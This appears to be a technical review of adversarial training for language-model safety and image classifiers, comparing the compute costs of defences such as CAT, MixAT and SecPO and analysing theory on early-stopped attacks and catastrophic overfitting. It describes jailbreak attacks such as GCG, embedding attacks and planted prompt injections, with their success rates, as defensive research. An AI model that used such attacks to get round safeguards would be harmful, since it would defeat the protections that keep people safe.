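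Operation counts predict running time only roughly, even for similar methods. With eight attack steps each, CAT should need about 5% fewer operations than LAT, but in He and colleagues' timings it took 21% longer per step on Pythia and 33% longer on Qwen. Their own method, which runs the attack on a pruned copy of the model, cut Qwen's operations by 41% but its time by only 13%. They attribute the difference to fixed overhead such as launching programs on the GPU, synchronising them and moving data in memory. Taking fewer attack steps would also leave some of this overhead in place, so it should save less time than the formula predicts.

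### What attacks on text add to the price

The GCG variant of MixAT adds a small amount of discrete attack to a continuous method and takes much longer to train. In this variant, 10% of the harmful examples come from GCG, 45% are reworded requests and 45% are plain requests, and the embedding attack runs on top of all of them. GCG takes 100 steps per prompt instead of the usual 500. On the same type of GPU, training took 7.7 times as long on Zephyr and Llama 3 and 8.1 times as long on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper's text gives the increase as eight-fold in one place and five-fold in another, but its reported running times support the eight-fold figure.

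These times agree with the known running time of GCG. If MixAT kept CAT's eight harmful examples per update, 300 updates would include about 240 GCG prompts, or 24,000 GCG steps. The extra 13.9 H200 hours on Zephyr would then average about 2.1 seconds per step, close to the 2.4 seconds that Mazeika and colleagues reported on an A100.

The extra compute produced a clear gain in robustness against GCG and a smaller one overall. *MIXAT* tested each model on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. It also counted the requests on which at least one attack worked, which measures how a model would fare against an attacker who tries every attack.

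| Model | GCG's success rate, MixAT | GCG's success rate, MixAT with GCG | At least one attack succeeds, MixAT | At least one attack succeeds, MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 12.5% | 2.5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion weights | 5% | 2.5% | 15% | 5% |

On Llama 3, GCG succeeded on nine requests before the change and one after it, for an extra $56. On Qwen, its successes fell from two to one, for an extra $212, and a difference of one request could easily be chance. The variant also made Zephyr more cautious. Zephyr answered 56% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 74% under plain MixAT. On Llama 3 and Qwen, this share rose by six to eight points.

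*SecPO* reports a much higher cost for a defence that relies entirely on text attacks. The defence trains a Llama model with eight billion weights to ignore instructions planted in its data. For each of 19,157 training examples, one commercial language model proposed eight injections at a time over 30 rounds, the model in training responded to each one, and a second commercial model scored the responses. This produced about 4.6 million injections. The run took 18 hours on 16 H200s, or 288 GPU hours. At the prices in *MIXAT* this would cost about $1,440, before any fees for the two commercial models. That is 45 times the price of CAT on a Llama model of the same size, though the two defences address different attacks and CAT trained on far fewer harmful examples.

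A gradient-guided search would not have taken less compute. *SecPO* estimates that the fastest gradient-based text attacks take about one GPU minute per example, or 319 GPU hours for the whole training set before any weight updates. The paper also reports that an embedding attack was faster but not effective.

A second run allows a rough estimate of how much of the 288 GPU hours went to the attack. Training a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on the injections saved from the first run took 7 hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU hours. A model with eight billion weights needs roughly 30% as much arithmetic per token, so its updates alone would take about 17 GPU hours. By this estimate, the attack used over 90% of the GPU time in the first run, compared with about half of the passes in CAT.

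### Testing a model can cost more than training it

At 20 minutes per prompt, running GCG on 40 prompts takes 13.3 A100 hours, the same time that *MIXAT* reports for training CAT on Zephyr. A developer who adds a second compute-intensive attack will therefore use more GPU time to test the model than to train it.

Xhonneux and colleagues report at least 1,904 GPU hours for all of their experiments. The paper describes about 20 trained models, most of them smaller than seven billion weights. Even at 13.3 GPU hours each, training them would account for about 270 GPU hours. Unreported trial runs probably used some of the rest, but attacks on the finished models most likely used the majority. The researchers say they used only the first 40 prompts of their test set because attacks require so much computation. For the same reason, they tested their single-step model only against GCG.

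A sample of 40 prompts can show that training helped, but it can't separate two good settings. If no attack succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 9% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If training with ten attack steps gives a true success rate of 5% and training with one step gives 10%, the standard formula gives about 430 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running GCG on that many prompts would take about 145 A100 hours per model, or roughly $215, more than ten times the price of training the model.

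Reducing K, the number of attack steps, might save a developer $10 on a CAT run, but testing whether the model became weaker could cost hundreds of dollars. *SecPO* cites the cost of testing as the reason it couldn't systematically study how its results depend on the training settings, and *MIXAT* says this cost forced it to use small samples, which made its results noisier.

The price of a test also depends on which model writes the attacks. *SecPO* includes a test on 80 tasks for AI agents, with up to 800 attempts per task. With an expensive commercial attacker, a successful attack took 227 attempts and cost $34.90 on average, or about 15 cents per attempt. At that rate, each of the 73 tasks on which the attack failed would have cost about $120, and the whole test about $9,000. The researchers then rebuilt the attack with cheaper models and estimated that the same test would cost under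 $200, even if every attack failed. Training the tested model took 56 H200 hours, or about $280 at *MIXAT*'s prices, so testing would cost much more than training with the expensive attacker and somewhat less with the cheaper models.

### The ratios side by side

Each row divides the cost of the first item by the cost of the second, which is the baseline.

| Comparison | Ratio | Unit | Origin of the figures |
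|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 to CAT or CAPO, one attacked prompt | 128.5 | Model passes | Calculated by Xhonneux and colleagues |
| R2D2 to CAPO, whole run | 299 | Model passes | Calculated by Xhonneux and colleagues from assumed R2D2 settings |
| R2D2 to CAT, whole run | 708 | Model passes | Same totals as the row above |
| R2D2 to LAT, whole run | 729 | Model passes | Calculated by Sheshadri and colleagues |
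| R2D2 to LAT, whole run | 36 | GPU hours | Measured by Sheshadri and colleagues |
| R2D2 to CAT, whole run | 9.6 | A100 hours and dollars | *MIXAT*, with R2D2's time taken from its designers |
| R2D2 to LAT, whole run | 23 | Dollars | *MIXAT*, with different GPUs for the two methods |
| R2D2 to CAT or CAPO, one update | 490 | Seconds on one A100 | Measured by Xhonneux and colleagues; doubtful |
| R2D2 to CAT, one training step | 20.3 (Llama), 4.4 (Qwen), 5.0 (Pythia) | Arithmetic operations | Estimated by He and colleagues for a cheaper R2D2 |
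| R2D2 to LAT, one training step | 22.5 (Llama), 5.0 (Qwen), 5.7 (Pythia) | Arithmetic operations | Estimated by He and colleagues for a cheaper R2D2 |
| MixAT with GCG to plain MixAT, whole run | 7.7 to 8.1 | H200 hours | Measured in *MIXAT* |
| New text attacks on an 8-billion-weight model to saved attacks on a 27-billion-weight model | 5.1 | H200 hours | Measured in *SecPO* |
| GCG test on 40 prompts to one CAT training run | 1.0 | A100 hours | Mazeika and colleagues' time per prompt; CAT's time from *MIXAT* |

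## What theory says about an attack stopped early

When an attack stops early, the training loss understates the true worst-case loss, and the model can look more robust than it is. The difference between the two losses is the inner gap. No one can compute it exactly for a language model, because that would require knowing the true worst-case loss. Theory can still describe how the gap distorts the weight update and when a single attack step is enough to keep the gap small.

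### Danskin's theorem

The outer update needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights. The worst perturbation itself depends on the weights, so a small change to them may make a different perturbation the worst one. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, shows when training can ignore this dependence. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss within the radius at weights θ. If exactly one perturbation δ* reaches that maximum, then

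$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*)$$

Training can therefore find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and compute the gradient as if the perturbed prompt were an ordinary input. This works because the loss is nearly flat around its peak, so when an update shifts the peak slightly, the loss at the old position is still close to the maximum.

The theorem covers only the true maximum, which real attacks rarely reach. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, and justifies the method by its good results in practice. Mądry and colleagues argue in partial defence that if the attack stops at a local peak, that peak is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the theorem holds within that region. The update then lowers the loss at the perturbation the attack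 found, but not necessarily at worse perturbations elsewhere.

### How an inexact perturbation distorts the update

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, put a limit on the error. They use a quantity c to measure how far an attack is from finished. It estimates, from the slope at the attack's current position, how much the loss could still rise if the attack moved to the best allowed point. It is zero when the loss slopes upward in no allowed direction. Computing c takes one forward and one backward pass at the final perturbation, so a developer could monitor it with the compute of one more attack step.

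Their bound makes two assumptions. The weight gradient may change by at most M for each unit that the perturbation moves. The loss must also be strongly concave within the radius, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount μ, like a dome with a single peak. The error in the weight gradient is then at most

$$M\sqrt{c/\mu}$$

The limit on the error is proportional to the square root of c, so halving the limit requires a c four times smaller. On a dome, ordinary gradient steps of a suitable size shrink the remaining distance to the peak by a constant factor each time, so a few more steps can make c that small.

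Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how well the training run can do. One term in the limit shrinks as the number of weight updates grows, but the other, 2M²c/μ, stays the same, so longer training can't make up for an attack that always stops too soon.

The weak point is the assumption that the loss is dome-shaped, since Wang and colleagues themselves describe the inner problem as generally non-concave. The bound also becomes very large when the loss is almost flat or straight, because μ is then close to zero, even though a straight slope is the easiest surface to attack.

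In their experiments on image classifiers, replacing ten-step attacks with a single-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs made the final model more robust, which the bound doesn't predict. They then designed a schedule that stops each attack once c falls below a threshold, and lowers the threshold as training goes on. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 40.0% to 42.4%. The bound treats a smaller c as better at every update, but in these runs a small c mattered mostly late in training.

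### When several perturbations are equally bad

Danskin's theorem gives a single gradient only when the worst perturbation is unique. Mądry and colleagues concluded that, even when several perturbations tie for worst, descending along the gradient at any one of them would lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample.

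Training against only one of several worst-case perturbations can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). If the attack finds only the first, a gradient step changes the weights by t(−1, −2) for some small t. The loss at the first perturbation falls by about 5t, but the loss at the second rises by about 3t, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step of t(−1, 0), the average of the two descent steps, would lower both losses by about t.

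Latorre and colleagues propose a method that finds several adversarial examples for each input. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method then searches for the best weighted mixture of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, models trained this way became robust faster early in training, but ordinary PGD training still gave better results on networks with a common design. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain why, so the practical importance of ties is unclear. If ties matter for language models, extra steps in a single attack won't help, and the developer would need several attacks per prompt.

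### When one step is enough

Suppose the loss is exactly linear within the radius ε, and let g be its gradient at the unperturbed prompt. The loss then rises fastest along g, so the best perturbation is a step of length ε in that direction. It raises the loss by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. One step of this length finds the exact maximum, and further steps cannot improve on it.

The step must suit the shape of the allowed region, however. Xhonneux and colleagues define their attack with a formula that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, but they limit the perturbation's Euclidean length. For the gradient (0.8, −0.3) and a radius of 0.05, the best perturbation raises a linear loss by 0.043, while a sign step raises it by 0.039, or 91% as much. With thousands of normally distributed gradient coordinates, a sign step would achieve about 80% of the best increase. More steps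 wouldn't help on a linear loss, because each one pushes in the same direction and the projection returns the perturbation to the same point. Fu and Wang avoid this by dividing the gradient by its length instead of taking signs.

Real losses bend. Let β be the largest curvature within the radius, meaning that the gradient changes by at most β for each unit moved. The loss at any perturbation δ then differs from its straight-line estimate by at most half of β times the squared length of δ:

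$$\big|L(\delta)-L(0)-g\cdot\delta\big|\le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|^2\le\tfrac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2$$

The true maximum is therefore at most L(0) + ε‖g‖ + βε²/2, and one full step along g reaches at least L(0) + ε‖g‖ − βε²/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives the largest possible gap:

$$\text{one-step inner gap}\le\beta\varepsilon^2$$

If the gradient has length 1 and the curvature is 1, a single step at radius 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.1, which is at most 0.01 less than the strongest attack within that radius. At radius 1, the gap could be as large as the expected gain, and the step is guaranteed only half of that gain. At radius 2, the bound no longer guarantees any gain. Single-step attacks are therefore most reliable when the radius is small relative to the curvature. On images, Mądry and colleagues found that a single step at small radii produced nearly the same perturbations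 as PGD.

In continuous adversarial training, the radius ε applies to each token separately. The perturbation to a prompt of n tokens can have a total squared length of up to nε², so the bound becomes βnε². Each token's perturbation also adds to the gain, so a longer prompt doesn't necessarily make a single step worse in relative terms.

The bound applies to fixed model weights, but training changes them. An update that makes the loss more curved near the prompt can widen the one-step gap and so lower the training loss, even if the true maximum doesn't change. Single-step training therefore favors curvature that makes its attack less accurate. Catastrophic overfitting in image models is the extreme case.

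### A worked example of overshoot and a false peak

An example with two coordinates shows how an attack can fail. Let the radius be 1, and let the loss at the perturbation (a, b) be

$$L = a - 1.5a^2 + 2b^2$$

The loss without an attack is 0. The gradient is (1 − 3a, 4b), which equals (1, 0) at the starting point (0, 0), so the loss initially has a slope along a and none along b. The highest loss within the radius is about 2.07, at a = 1/7 and b = ±0.99, which is almost entirely along b, the direction with no initial slope.

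| Attack | Where it ends | Loss | Inner gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.07 |
| One full step of length 1 from zero | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 2.57 |
| Many small steps from zero | (1/3, 0) | 0.17 | 1.90 |
| 10 small steps from (0, 0.01) | (0.32, 0.29) | 0.33 | 1.74 |
| 20 small steps from (0, 0.01) | (0.15, 0.99) | 2.07 | under 0.01 |

The full step overshoots because the loss along a rises only until a = 1/3. It then falls, and the attack ends at a lower loss than it started with. Training on this perturbation would use an easier input than the original. Repeating the step wouldn't help, because the gradient at (1, 0) points back towards the start and a second step of the same length returns the attack to (0, 0). The curvature here is at most 4, so the bound limits the gap to 4, and the actual gap is 2.57.

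Small steps fix the overshoot but stop at a saddle point, (1/3, 0), where the gradient is exactly zero because the loss is at its highest along a and at its lowest along b. Wang and colleagues' quantity c is also zero there, which would normally indicate a finished attack, but the gap is 1.90. Their bound doesn't apply because the loss curves upwards along b.

Moving the starting point by 0.01 along b changes the outcome. With plain gradient steps of size 0.1, each step multiplies b by 1.4 and the distance between a and 1/3 by 0.7. After a few steps, a is close to 1/3 while b is still too small to affect the loss much. The loss rises only from 0.16 to 0.19 between the fourth and seventh steps, so it could easily seem to have levelled off, but it passes 2.0 at the fourteenth step. A loss that flattens after a few steps is therefore weak evidence that the attack is close to the maximum.

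Mądry and colleagues start their attack on image classifiers from a random point. They see no need for several starts per update, because each image gets a new random start the next time training reaches it. Fu and Wang start their attack on language models from zero. A real embedding has thousands of coordinates, so an attack is unlikely to stop exactly on a false peak as it does here. The more realistic danger is the slow escape in the fourth row of the table, where most of the gap remains after ten steps.

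### Why training a language model isn't a pure min–max problem

Danskin's theorem assumes that the attack raises the same loss that the outer update lowers. The targeted attacks on language models break this assumption because they raise only the likelihood of one harmful answer, while the outer loss also contains the toward and utility losses.

The three terms of the outer loss differ in how much trouble they cause. CAT's attack maximises exactly the away loss, so Danskin's theorem would apply to that term alone. The utility loss doesn't depend on the perturbation, so training can simply add its gradient. The difficulty comes from the toward loss, which training evaluates at a perturbation chosen for another purpose. Write T for the toward loss, A for the away loss, and δ* for the perturbation that maximises A. The full gradient of their sum is

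$$\nabla_\theta T+\nabla_\theta A+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta T$$

Training computes the first two terms and omits the third, which describes how the toward loss changes when a change in the weights moves the worst perturbation, δ*. The corresponding term for the away loss is zero because that loss is at its peak at δ*. The toward loss generally isn't at a peak there, so the omitted term remains even if the attack finds the exact maximum.

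How much this matters depends on how closely the two objectives agree. The probabilities of all first tokens add up to one, so an attack that gives a harmful opening a 90% chance leaves at most 10% for the refusal and raises both losses. But late in training, an attack may raise the harmful answer's probability from one in a hundred million to one in a million while the refusal stays almost certain, so the perturbation tests the refusal very little.

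The remedy that Xhonneux and colleagues leave for future work is a second attack aimed at the refusal, which would add as many passes as doubling K. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) also argue, for images, against the pure min–max form, in which the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss.

The effect of a weak attack also depends on the losses used. CAT clamps the away loss at a threshold, below which it has almost no effect on the weights. Suppose the threshold is −5, a short attack reaches an away loss of −6, and a full attack would reach −3. With the short attack, the away loss on this example barely changes the weights.

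In CAPO, a stronger attack can lower the training loss, because the loss is the squared distance between the model's preference for the safe answer and a target margin. If the preference is below the margin, an attack that weakens it raises the loss, as intended. If the preference is above the margin, weakening it toward the margin lowers the loss.

### Fu and Wang's robustness bound

Fu and Wang analyse a simplified model that they can solve mathematically. Each prompt contains N examples of a linear relationship, followed by a query whose value the model has to predict. The relationship changes with every prompt, so the model must infer it from the examples. For instance, the examples in one prompt might all follow y = 3x, and those in the next might follow y = −2x. The model is a linear transformer, which has a single attention layer without the usual non-linear functions, and an embedding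 matrix that converts the inputs to vectors.

During training, an attacker perturbs the embedding of each example by at most ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last m examples in the original input space, each by at most ρ. This mirrors the situation of a language model that trains on embedding attacks and then meets attacks written in text. Fu and Wang prove that the error under the test attack is at most

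$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+m\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius makes the bound on the error smaller. According to Fu and Wang, this explains why training on embedding perturbations protects against attacks in the input space. They also derive a regulariser for the embedding matrix from the same formula.

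Besides a linear model, the result assumes Gaussian inputs, weights initialised in a specific pattern, and training by continuous gradient flow, an idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely small updates. The embeddings must also have no more dimensions than the inputs. The theorem doesn't determine how the embedding matrix changes with ε, so comparing two radii requires assuming that its singular values stay about the same. The effect is strongly non-linear. Ignoring the constants that the notation hides, a radius equal to σ_min halves the main term, while one a tenth as large reduces it by only 0.01%.

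Training that lowers the error bound may also make the model less useful. In the solution that Fu and Wang derive, the model's predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows, if the embedding matrix stays fixed. A model that always predicts zero is perfectly robust but useless, because it ignores its context. At a very large radius, the constant that remains in the bound is the average squared value of the answers. Under their definition of error, always predicting zero gives half that amount, so the theorem never guarantees better performance than ignoring the prompt. It shows that a larger radius limits the damage an attacker can do, but not that the model remains good at its task.

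The theorem starts from the exact worst-case loss, which Fu and Wang replace with a formula that is always at least as high. The model in the theorem trains on this formula and never runs an attack, so the number of attack steps, K, doesn't appear in the theorem. A real attack with few steps reaches a loss at or below the true maximum, so the guarantee doesn't transfer to a model trained with a short attack.

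Adding K to this model would reveal little. Under the model's assumptions, the weights that would make the prediction nonlinear in the perturbation start at zero and stay there, so the prediction is linear. Unless the original prediction was already perfect, one step of length ε along the gradient therefore reaches the exact maximum of the loss, and more steps cannot improve on it.

The analysis does support one practical rule, which is that the steps must be able to cover the radius. In their language-model experiments, Fu and Wang use a radius of 0.05 and ten steps of length 0.01, so an attack that keeps its direction reaches the edge after five steps. Cutting K to one without changing the step size would shrink the effective radius to 0.01 and reduce the ε⁴ in the bound by a factor of 625. A developer who reduces K should therefore lengthen the steps, at the risk of overshooting. Once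 the steps can cover the radius, adding more may help little. Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers with 10 to 40 steps, each one-sixth of the radius, and found very similar robustness. Fu and Wang kept the radius and K fixed in all their language-model experiments, so they did not test the predicted benefit of a larger radius or the effect of fewer steps on those models.

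## What image models showed: multi-step, free and single-step training

Image classifiers provide much more evidence on short attacks than language models do, including evidence of a failure that does not show up in the training loss.

Most of the studies use CIFAR-10 and limit how much the attack may change each colour value of a pixel. These values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Unlike with attack success rate, higher is better.

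### Multi-step training and its price

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, taking seven PGD steps of size 2/255 before every weight update. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Its accuracy was higher under weaker attacks, at 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 56.1% under a single-step attack.

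Measured training times come close to the rule that K attack steps multiply the work of ordinary training by K + 1. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes for ordinary training of a wide CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for seven-step training, a factor of 6.9 where the rule predicts 8. It also cites a run with 30 attack steps on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, that took 31 times the compute of ordinary training and used 128 GPUs.

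The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) saves compute by attacking in a single step, moving every pixel value by the full radius ε in the direction that raises the loss. Because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, this is the best possible attack if the loss is linear within the radius. Training with FGSM takes only twice as much compute as ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues found that training against FGSM failed at large radii. The network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces, did poorly on clean images, and had no robustness against PGD. At small radii, where the curvature bound keeps the inner gap small, FGSM was a reasonable training attack.

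### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues looked for a way to keep several attack steps without paying for them. A backward pass for the weights already runs through the whole network, so carrying it on to the pixels adds almost nothing. Their method, "free" adversarial training, uses every backward pass twice:

1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
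2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which give the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels together.
3. Update the weights. With the pixel gradient from the same pass, move the perturbation by a full step of ε and clip it back into the allowed range.
4. Repeat on the same batch m times, then go on to the next batch.

Training then makes 1/m as many passes over the data, so the number of weight updates is the same as in ordinary training. Each image still receives m attack steps every time its batch comes up. The drawback is that the weights change between those steps, so each step uses a gradient from slightly older weights.

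On CIFAR-10, free training with eight replays took 785 minutes and reached 46.3% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack with ten restarts. Training with a seven-step attack took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.5%. More replays strengthened the training attack but lowered clean accuracy, from 91.5% with two replays to 83.9% with ten. Under the 20-step attack without restarts, robust accuracy rose from 33.9% with two replays to 46.8% with eight, then fell to 46.3% with ten.

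Free training did less well on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, free training with four replays took 3,016 minutes and reached 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack. Ordinary two-step PGD training took 3.5 times as long and reached 36.3%. Shafahi and colleagues closed most of the accuracy gap by training a larger network, which took about 2.4 times as long as the smaller one.

### One step from a random start

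Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to single-step training but started the attack from a random point within the radius. The attack takes one FGSM step of 1.25ε from that point and clips the result. It needs two backward passes per image, twice as many as free training, but training converged in far fewer passes over the data.

All the networks below were trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with the same fast training schedule and tested against a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

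| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, eight replays | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

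Adding a random start raised the robust accuracy of single-step training from zero to the level of free training, 4.6 points below training with seven PGD steps. Single-step training worked only within a range of step sizes, and a step of 16/255 brought robust accuracy back to zero.

Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, against about 80 hours for the original PGD training. With the same learning-rate schedule, low-precision arithmetic and smaller network, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. The attack therefore accounts for a factor of only 2.8 in the 783-fold speedup, and everything else accounts for about 284. Per epoch, PGD took 4.1 times as long as the single step, close to the factor of 4 expected from eight pairs of forward and backward passes against two. As with the 299-fold figure for language models, a large part of the ratio comes from shorter training.

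On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, single-step training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours. Free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours, or 39 hours with the same low-precision arithmetic, and had higher clean accuracy, 64.4% against 60.9%.

Wong and colleagues also tested robustness without relying on an attack. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, they used a solver that can prove that no perturbation within a given radius changes the answer. At a radius of 0.1 (with pixel values between 0 and 1), the solver proved this for 96.8% of digits after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. So training with a weak attack can produce real robustness, at least on an easy task. The solver was too slow for larger networks or for the full training radius of 0.3.

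### Catastrophic overfitting during a training run

The zeros in the table come from a sudden event late in training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded one on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Single-step training went well for about 22 epochs (passes over the training data). During that time, the loss PGD reached was never more than 5% above the loss FGSM reached, so the inner gap was small, at least as measured by PGD.

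Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. At the same time, accuracy under FGSM, the single-step attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, about as high as accuracy on clean images. Someone monitoring only the loss on the training attack would have seen a sudden improvement.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that catastrophic overfitting occurred around epoch 13 in a similar run, and that it also happens with a one-step attack other than FGSM. Wong and colleagues found that the perturbations that fooled a collapsed network tended to lie between the original image and the edge of the allowed range. An FGSM step from zero produces only changes of the full size ε, and they suggest that the network had become robust only to changes of that size.

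After catastrophic overfitting, PGD succeeds even on the training images, whereas a model that overfits in the ordinary way does well on its training data and worse on new data. The collapse is therefore easy to detect during training. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped.

Early stopping only partly fixes single-step training. When the step started from a zero perturbation, early stopping raised robust accuracy from 0% to 38.9%, but clean accuracy was 71.1%, about 14 points lower than in the full run. At ε = 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.2% robust accuracy from single-step training with a random start and early stopping, compared with 30.7% from ten-step PGD.

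### Gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD and then pushing the perturbation of every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range, which removed the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD.

They proposed that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. After clipping, an attack with a random start and a step of 10/255 moves pixel values by about 7/255 on average. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.4% robust accuracy with early stopping, compared with 45.6% for the random start. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the original image, where the linear approximation used by the single step is more accurate.

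To see when that estimate breaks down, they measured gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\;\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

Here η is random noise within the radius, and the cosine compares the gradient's direction at the image with its direction at a nearby point. It is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the two directions are unrelated. In the CIFAR-10 run, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, at the same moment as the collapse.

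In a network with only four filters (pattern detectors that scan the image), the cause was a single filter that had turned into an edge detector and amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers couldn't find a similarly small cause in deep networks.

The proposed remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as alignment falls. It prevented the collapse at every radius tested, up to 32/255, though clean accuracy at that radius was only 23%. Because the penalty depends on a gradient, training needs the gradient of a gradient, which made it three times slower than FGSM training. GradAlign therefore takes about six times as much computation as ordinary training and twice as much as two-step PGD. At ε = 8/255, two-step PGD was also slightly more robust, at 48.4% against 47.6%, so GradAlign is worth the extra computation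 only at larger radii.

High alignment early in training may also explain why Wang and colleagues got a more robust model by starting with single-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an alignment of 0.85 in a freshly initialised network, so one step is nearly as good as several at that point. Strong attacks can also stop a network from learning anything. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to raise the radius gradually over the first five epochs, because otherwise the networks could end up giving every image the same label.

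### Stronger noise

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a remedy that needs no extra passes. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to twice the radius, takes one step of size ε from the noisy image, and doesn't clip the result. It treats the noise as a change to the training data and not as part of the attack.

This is evidence against the explanation that random starts work by shortening the perturbation. At ε = 8/255, N-FGSM changes pixel values by roughly 12/255 on average, if the noise and the gradient's sign are unrelated. That is about 50% more than plain FGSM, yet training didn't collapse. FGSM without noise collapsed at every larger step size that de Jorge and colleagues tried. They found that the loss surface was as smooth after N-FGSM training as after GradAlign, and suggest that strong noise has the same effect as GradAlign's penalty. In both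 accounts, the single step fails when the loss bends sharply within the radius, but they differ on what prevents the bending.

The table gives de Jorge and colleagues' robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs and measured with the same 50-step, ten-restart test. The cost column counts forward–backward pairs relative to ordinary training. Free training's figure is above 1 because it ran for 96 epochs, while the others ran for 30.

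| Training attack | Cost | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 2 | 66.1% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 67.1% | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| PGD, two steps | 3 | 67.6% | 49.6% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| Free, eight replays | 3.2 | 62.5% | 46.0% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 6 | 67.1% | 48.1% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
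| PGD, ten steps | 11 | 68.3% | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

At a radius of 4/255, the choice of attack makes little difference, so it makes sense to use one step and save the compute. The differences grow with the radius. Ten-step PGD beats N-FGSM by 1.2 points at 4/255, 3.2 points at 8/255 and 4.5 points at 16/255. On SVHN, the gap is 8.3 points at 8/255 and 11.5 points at 12/255.

Two steps are not a safe minimum either. At 16/255, two-step PGD averaged 9.6% with a standard deviation of 13.4 points, which is consistent with one run staying robust and two collapsing. A developer who trained only once could have gotten the successful run and concluded that two steps were enough.

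Even the remedies need tuning. De Jorge and colleagues had to raise the noise or shrink the step for N-FGSM at some of the largest radii, and couldn't find a working GradAlign setting for a wide network on SVHN at radii of 6/255 and above. Their ImageNet results also conflict with those of Andriushchenko and Flammarion. At ε = 6/255, De Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM collapsed to 0.1% while FGSM with a random start held at 16.5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that the random start collapsed to 0.1% while plain FGSM held at 20.6%. The reversal may be due to chance, since neither group had the compute for many repeated runs at that scale, but it means that one experiment can't show whether single-step training will work in another.

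### Work from 2025 and 2026

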